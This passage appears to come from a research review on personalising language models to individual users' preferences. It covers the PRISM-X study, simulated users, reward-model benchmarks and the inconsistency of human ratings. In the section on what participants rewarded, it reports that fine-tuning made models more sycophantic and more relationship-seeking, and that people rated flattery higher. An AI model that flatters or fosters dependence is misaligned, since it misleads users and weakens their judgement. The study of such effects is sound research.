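All of those tests used stored ratings. For PRISM-X, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries after two years and let them talk to models trained on what they had said in 2023. Each person compared four versions of Meta's Llama, without knowing which was which:

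- **Generic.** Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
- **Pooled.** The same model after direct preference optimisation on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- **Personalised.** The same model after P-DPO, which learns tokens for each participant.
- **Prompted.** A Llama model with no extra training and a description of the participant in its prompt. The description contained either demographic details alone or also a summary of past preferences, and the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

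The researchers ran four rounds, three on the original kinds of topic and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants sent one message to all four models and picked the best answer. They then talked to every model, ranked the four, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's access, up to $10. The researchers also recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they wrote.

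| Model | Best first answer | Rating relative to generic | Weekly price relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone achieved three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.46 points were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.035). The difference in first choices was just short of significant (p = 0.054), and the final rankings did not differ reliably (p = 0.31). Fitting the model to individuals probably helped, but only slightly.

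In Li and colleagues' earlier test on PRISM, where GPT-4o played the users, P-DPO had win rates of 62–66% over ordinary direct preference optimisation. When the returning participants chose one of the two fine-tuned models' first answers, they chose the personalised model's about 53% of the time.

The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about larger commercial systems, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because the models were small and the prompts were not optimised. Participants also favoured longer answers, with every extra 100 characters multiplying the odds of being chosen by 1.57. First answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted models, 306 from the generic one and 355 from the fine-tuned ones. With length held constant, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, while the personalised model kept a lead over the generic one. The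 researchers take that lead as a sign that personalisation offers more than longer text. But pooled training also changes more than length, so comparing the personalised model with the generic one can't isolate the effect of the personal tokens.

### What the participants rewarded

Fine-tuning also changed the models' manner. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattery, excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as companions and claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on how specific their answers were.

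With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, and people may rate a flattering answer highly for some other reason. Still, they are consistent with a simple feedback loop in which people reward a trait, training strengthens it, and people reward the result again.

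The increases come from comparing both fine-tuned models with the two that had no extra training, so they don't show that personalisation makes flattery worse than pooled training does. The experiment also lasted only 52 minutes on average, and ratings at the end of a session can't measure the dependence and loss of disagreement that Kirk and colleagues worry about over months or years.

### How simulated participants differed

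The same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics and written statements. In one version, GPT-4o read the real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held the conversations itself. Both versions reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, although the first reversed the order of the personalised and pooled models, which had been close.

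Predictions for individuals were much worse. GPT-4o named the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, against 25% for guessing. The participants weren't perfectly consistent either. Their ratings and rankings in the same round agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first. When they held the conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best in 45% of rounds and the model in the last position best in 7%. Real participants ranked the model in each position best in between 23% and 29% of rounds. The simulated users were more polite, flattered the models more and kept to safe subjects such as remote work, while real people also brought up abortion and immigration.

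This matters for the methods in the two previous sections, many of which were tested only on artificial users. Such tests can show that an algorithm recovers preferences of a known form, and GPT-4o could apparently distinguish a popular model from an unpopular one. But the difference between personalised and pooled training is small and depends on individual judgements, which the simulation got wrong.

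### Larger gains where users disagree more

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways to build a reward model, with and without personalisation, on three datasets that differ in how much their users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often a user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six artificial users with opposing tastes | 100% | 51–59% |
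| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | Five people | 49% | 81–87% |

Accuracy differed between methods by up to 36% on P-SOUPS, but nearly all methods, including the pooled model, performed about equally well on the Reddit summaries. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well throughout. The best method, which trains shared and personal parts together with a loss like P-DPO's, improved on these separate models by up to 6%.

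Dong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the "room for personalization", the gap between what a pooled model achieves and how consistent each person is. If people repeat their own choices about 90% of the time, which the researchers consider the likely upper limit, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would leave only three to nine percentage points to gain on the Reddit summaries. The artificial users never contradict themselves, so they leave more room for personalization than real people with the same tastes would.

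A shortage of data is unlikely to explain why personalisation helped so little in the Reddit study, because the researchers chose the five people who had given the most annotations. But five people can't represent the public, and they may disagree less about summaries than about conversations on politics or religion.

Average results also don't show which users benefit. One of the artificial users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only a third of the time. The pooled model worked poorly for this user, a separate reward model worked well, and the best overall method worked only partly. Given 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user in the same dataset, a method that learns from small sets of examples did almost as well as a fully trained personal model. A typical PRISM participant rated enough first answers to form about 30 comparisons, but these cover only six prompts, and real people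 are less consistent than the artificial users.

Personalisation can also weaken a reward model's ability to recognise safe answers and sound reasoning. The researchers took a model that already had these abilities, trained it further on individual users, and tested it again. The abilities hardly changed after training on the Reddit data, but fell by up to 20% after training on the artificial users. Any narrow training can make a model lose earlier abilities, so the tastes of individual users may not be the whole cause, but a developer who fits one model per person would face the same loss whatever the cause.

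### Personal preferences that general models can guess

A benchmark can also appear to test personalisation when much of it doesn't. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,830 questions from different users, each with a short list of what that user needed from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those needs and one that deliberately didn't. A reward model passes if it prefers the first.

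Without information about the user, one would expect a score near 50%. Most models scored between 60% and 75%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash itself, reached 72–76% depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to overlap between personal needs and ordinary good advice. In one example, the user's list included communication with their supervisor, which a sensible answer to their problem at work would mention anyway. When Gemini received the list, it picked the right response 98–99% of the time.

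Some of the overlap may come from the way the pairs were made. Human annotators rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model could get some pairs right from general quality alone. Style may also contribute a little, since simple classifiers that used only common function words or measures such as sentence length got 61–65% right. However, rewording all the responses changed the reward models' accuracy by about two percentage points at most, so particular phrases can't explain much of the result.

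The baseline for any claim about personalisation is therefore what a model achieves without knowing the user, which may be far above chance. The benchmark also shows that applying a known preference is easy compared with inferring one. Giving general reward models the user's past questions usually made them worse. Using a separate model to first turn those questions into a list of likely needs avoided most of this decline and often improved performance. But none of the users chose between the responses, so the benchmark can't show how often real choices depend on such needs.

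### Why the gains with real people are small

People may not differ much, but Chen and colleagues found stable differences between them for several features, the largest for length. In units of each person's own spread of ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. That spread is large relative to the average, but about three quarters of the variation in ratings within a conversation remained unexplained.

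Suppose two answers differ by one standard deviation in length and are otherwise alike. On these figures, a rough calculation gives the chance that each person rates the longer one higher:

| Person's weight on length | Chance of preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 52% |
| Average | 56% |
| One standard deviation above average | 61% |

The best guess is the longer answer for all three. Knowing the person's weight makes the prediction better calibrated but doesn't change which answer is predicted, and accuracy on pairs depends only on that answer. So even when people really differ, knowing their weights may barely improve accuracy.

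Short histories are a second obstacle, since the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. They then simulated people with stable differences of the size they had found and also got low correlations, between 0.006 and 0.044, so the result from real people doesn't rule out stable weights. If the error shrinks in proportion to the number of conversations, the highest simulated correlation, which was for length, implies that someone would need roughly sixty conversations before their own estimate should count as much as the average. The other features would require more.

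People may also want different things on different occasions. In the same analysis, most features' weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Some of this variation was systematic, with length counting for more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. Unlike a fixed list of weights, a method that takes the request into account could use that kind of variation.

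In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the more radical argument that many ratings don't express a preference at all. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair rated by a single PRISM participant, they found 136 with scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

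The 44 cases can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. They also report an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with four fifths of the pairs differing by less than 15. Participants often rated a response next to several others, so they might reasonably give a greeting 50 beside equally bland replies and 10 beside better ones without changing their order of preference.

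Their second dataset, PluriHarms, avoids that problem because annotators rated how harmful single prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, mostly because consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the result. But the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much, so filtering may partly select the strictest raters rather than the most careful ones.

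The returning PRISM participants both ranked and rated the four models in the same round, which gives another measure of consistency. Judging from the published correlation, their rankings and ratings put a given pair in the same order about 78% of the time. If that also holds for single responses, a method that predicts 66% of pairs could gain at most about 12 points, and some of that gain would come from better pooled models. People's general wishes seemed steadier over two years. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still described them, though it is easy to agree with one's own words.

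Finally, the methods may be wasting information. Tests with artificial users show that personalised reward models can learn strong, consistent preferences from enough data. But Chen and colleagues tested mostly simple ways to use personal information, and combining the sliders with text features made predictions worse. If someone says they care about accuracy, a model that could judge whether the figure for the rice is right might make better use of that than one that only counts numbers. Kirk and colleagues suggest a different reason for their small margin. People tend to ask about their own concerns, so a pooled model that learns what suits each kind of question may already be partly personalised.

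These explanations are hard to separate in PRISM because its histories are short. After six conversations, a stable but unusual preference looks much like a passing one. A study could measure consistency directly by asking each person for dozens of judgements and later repeating some with the same alternatives. Researchers could then see whether the gains grow with longer histories or stop where people begin to contradict themselves.
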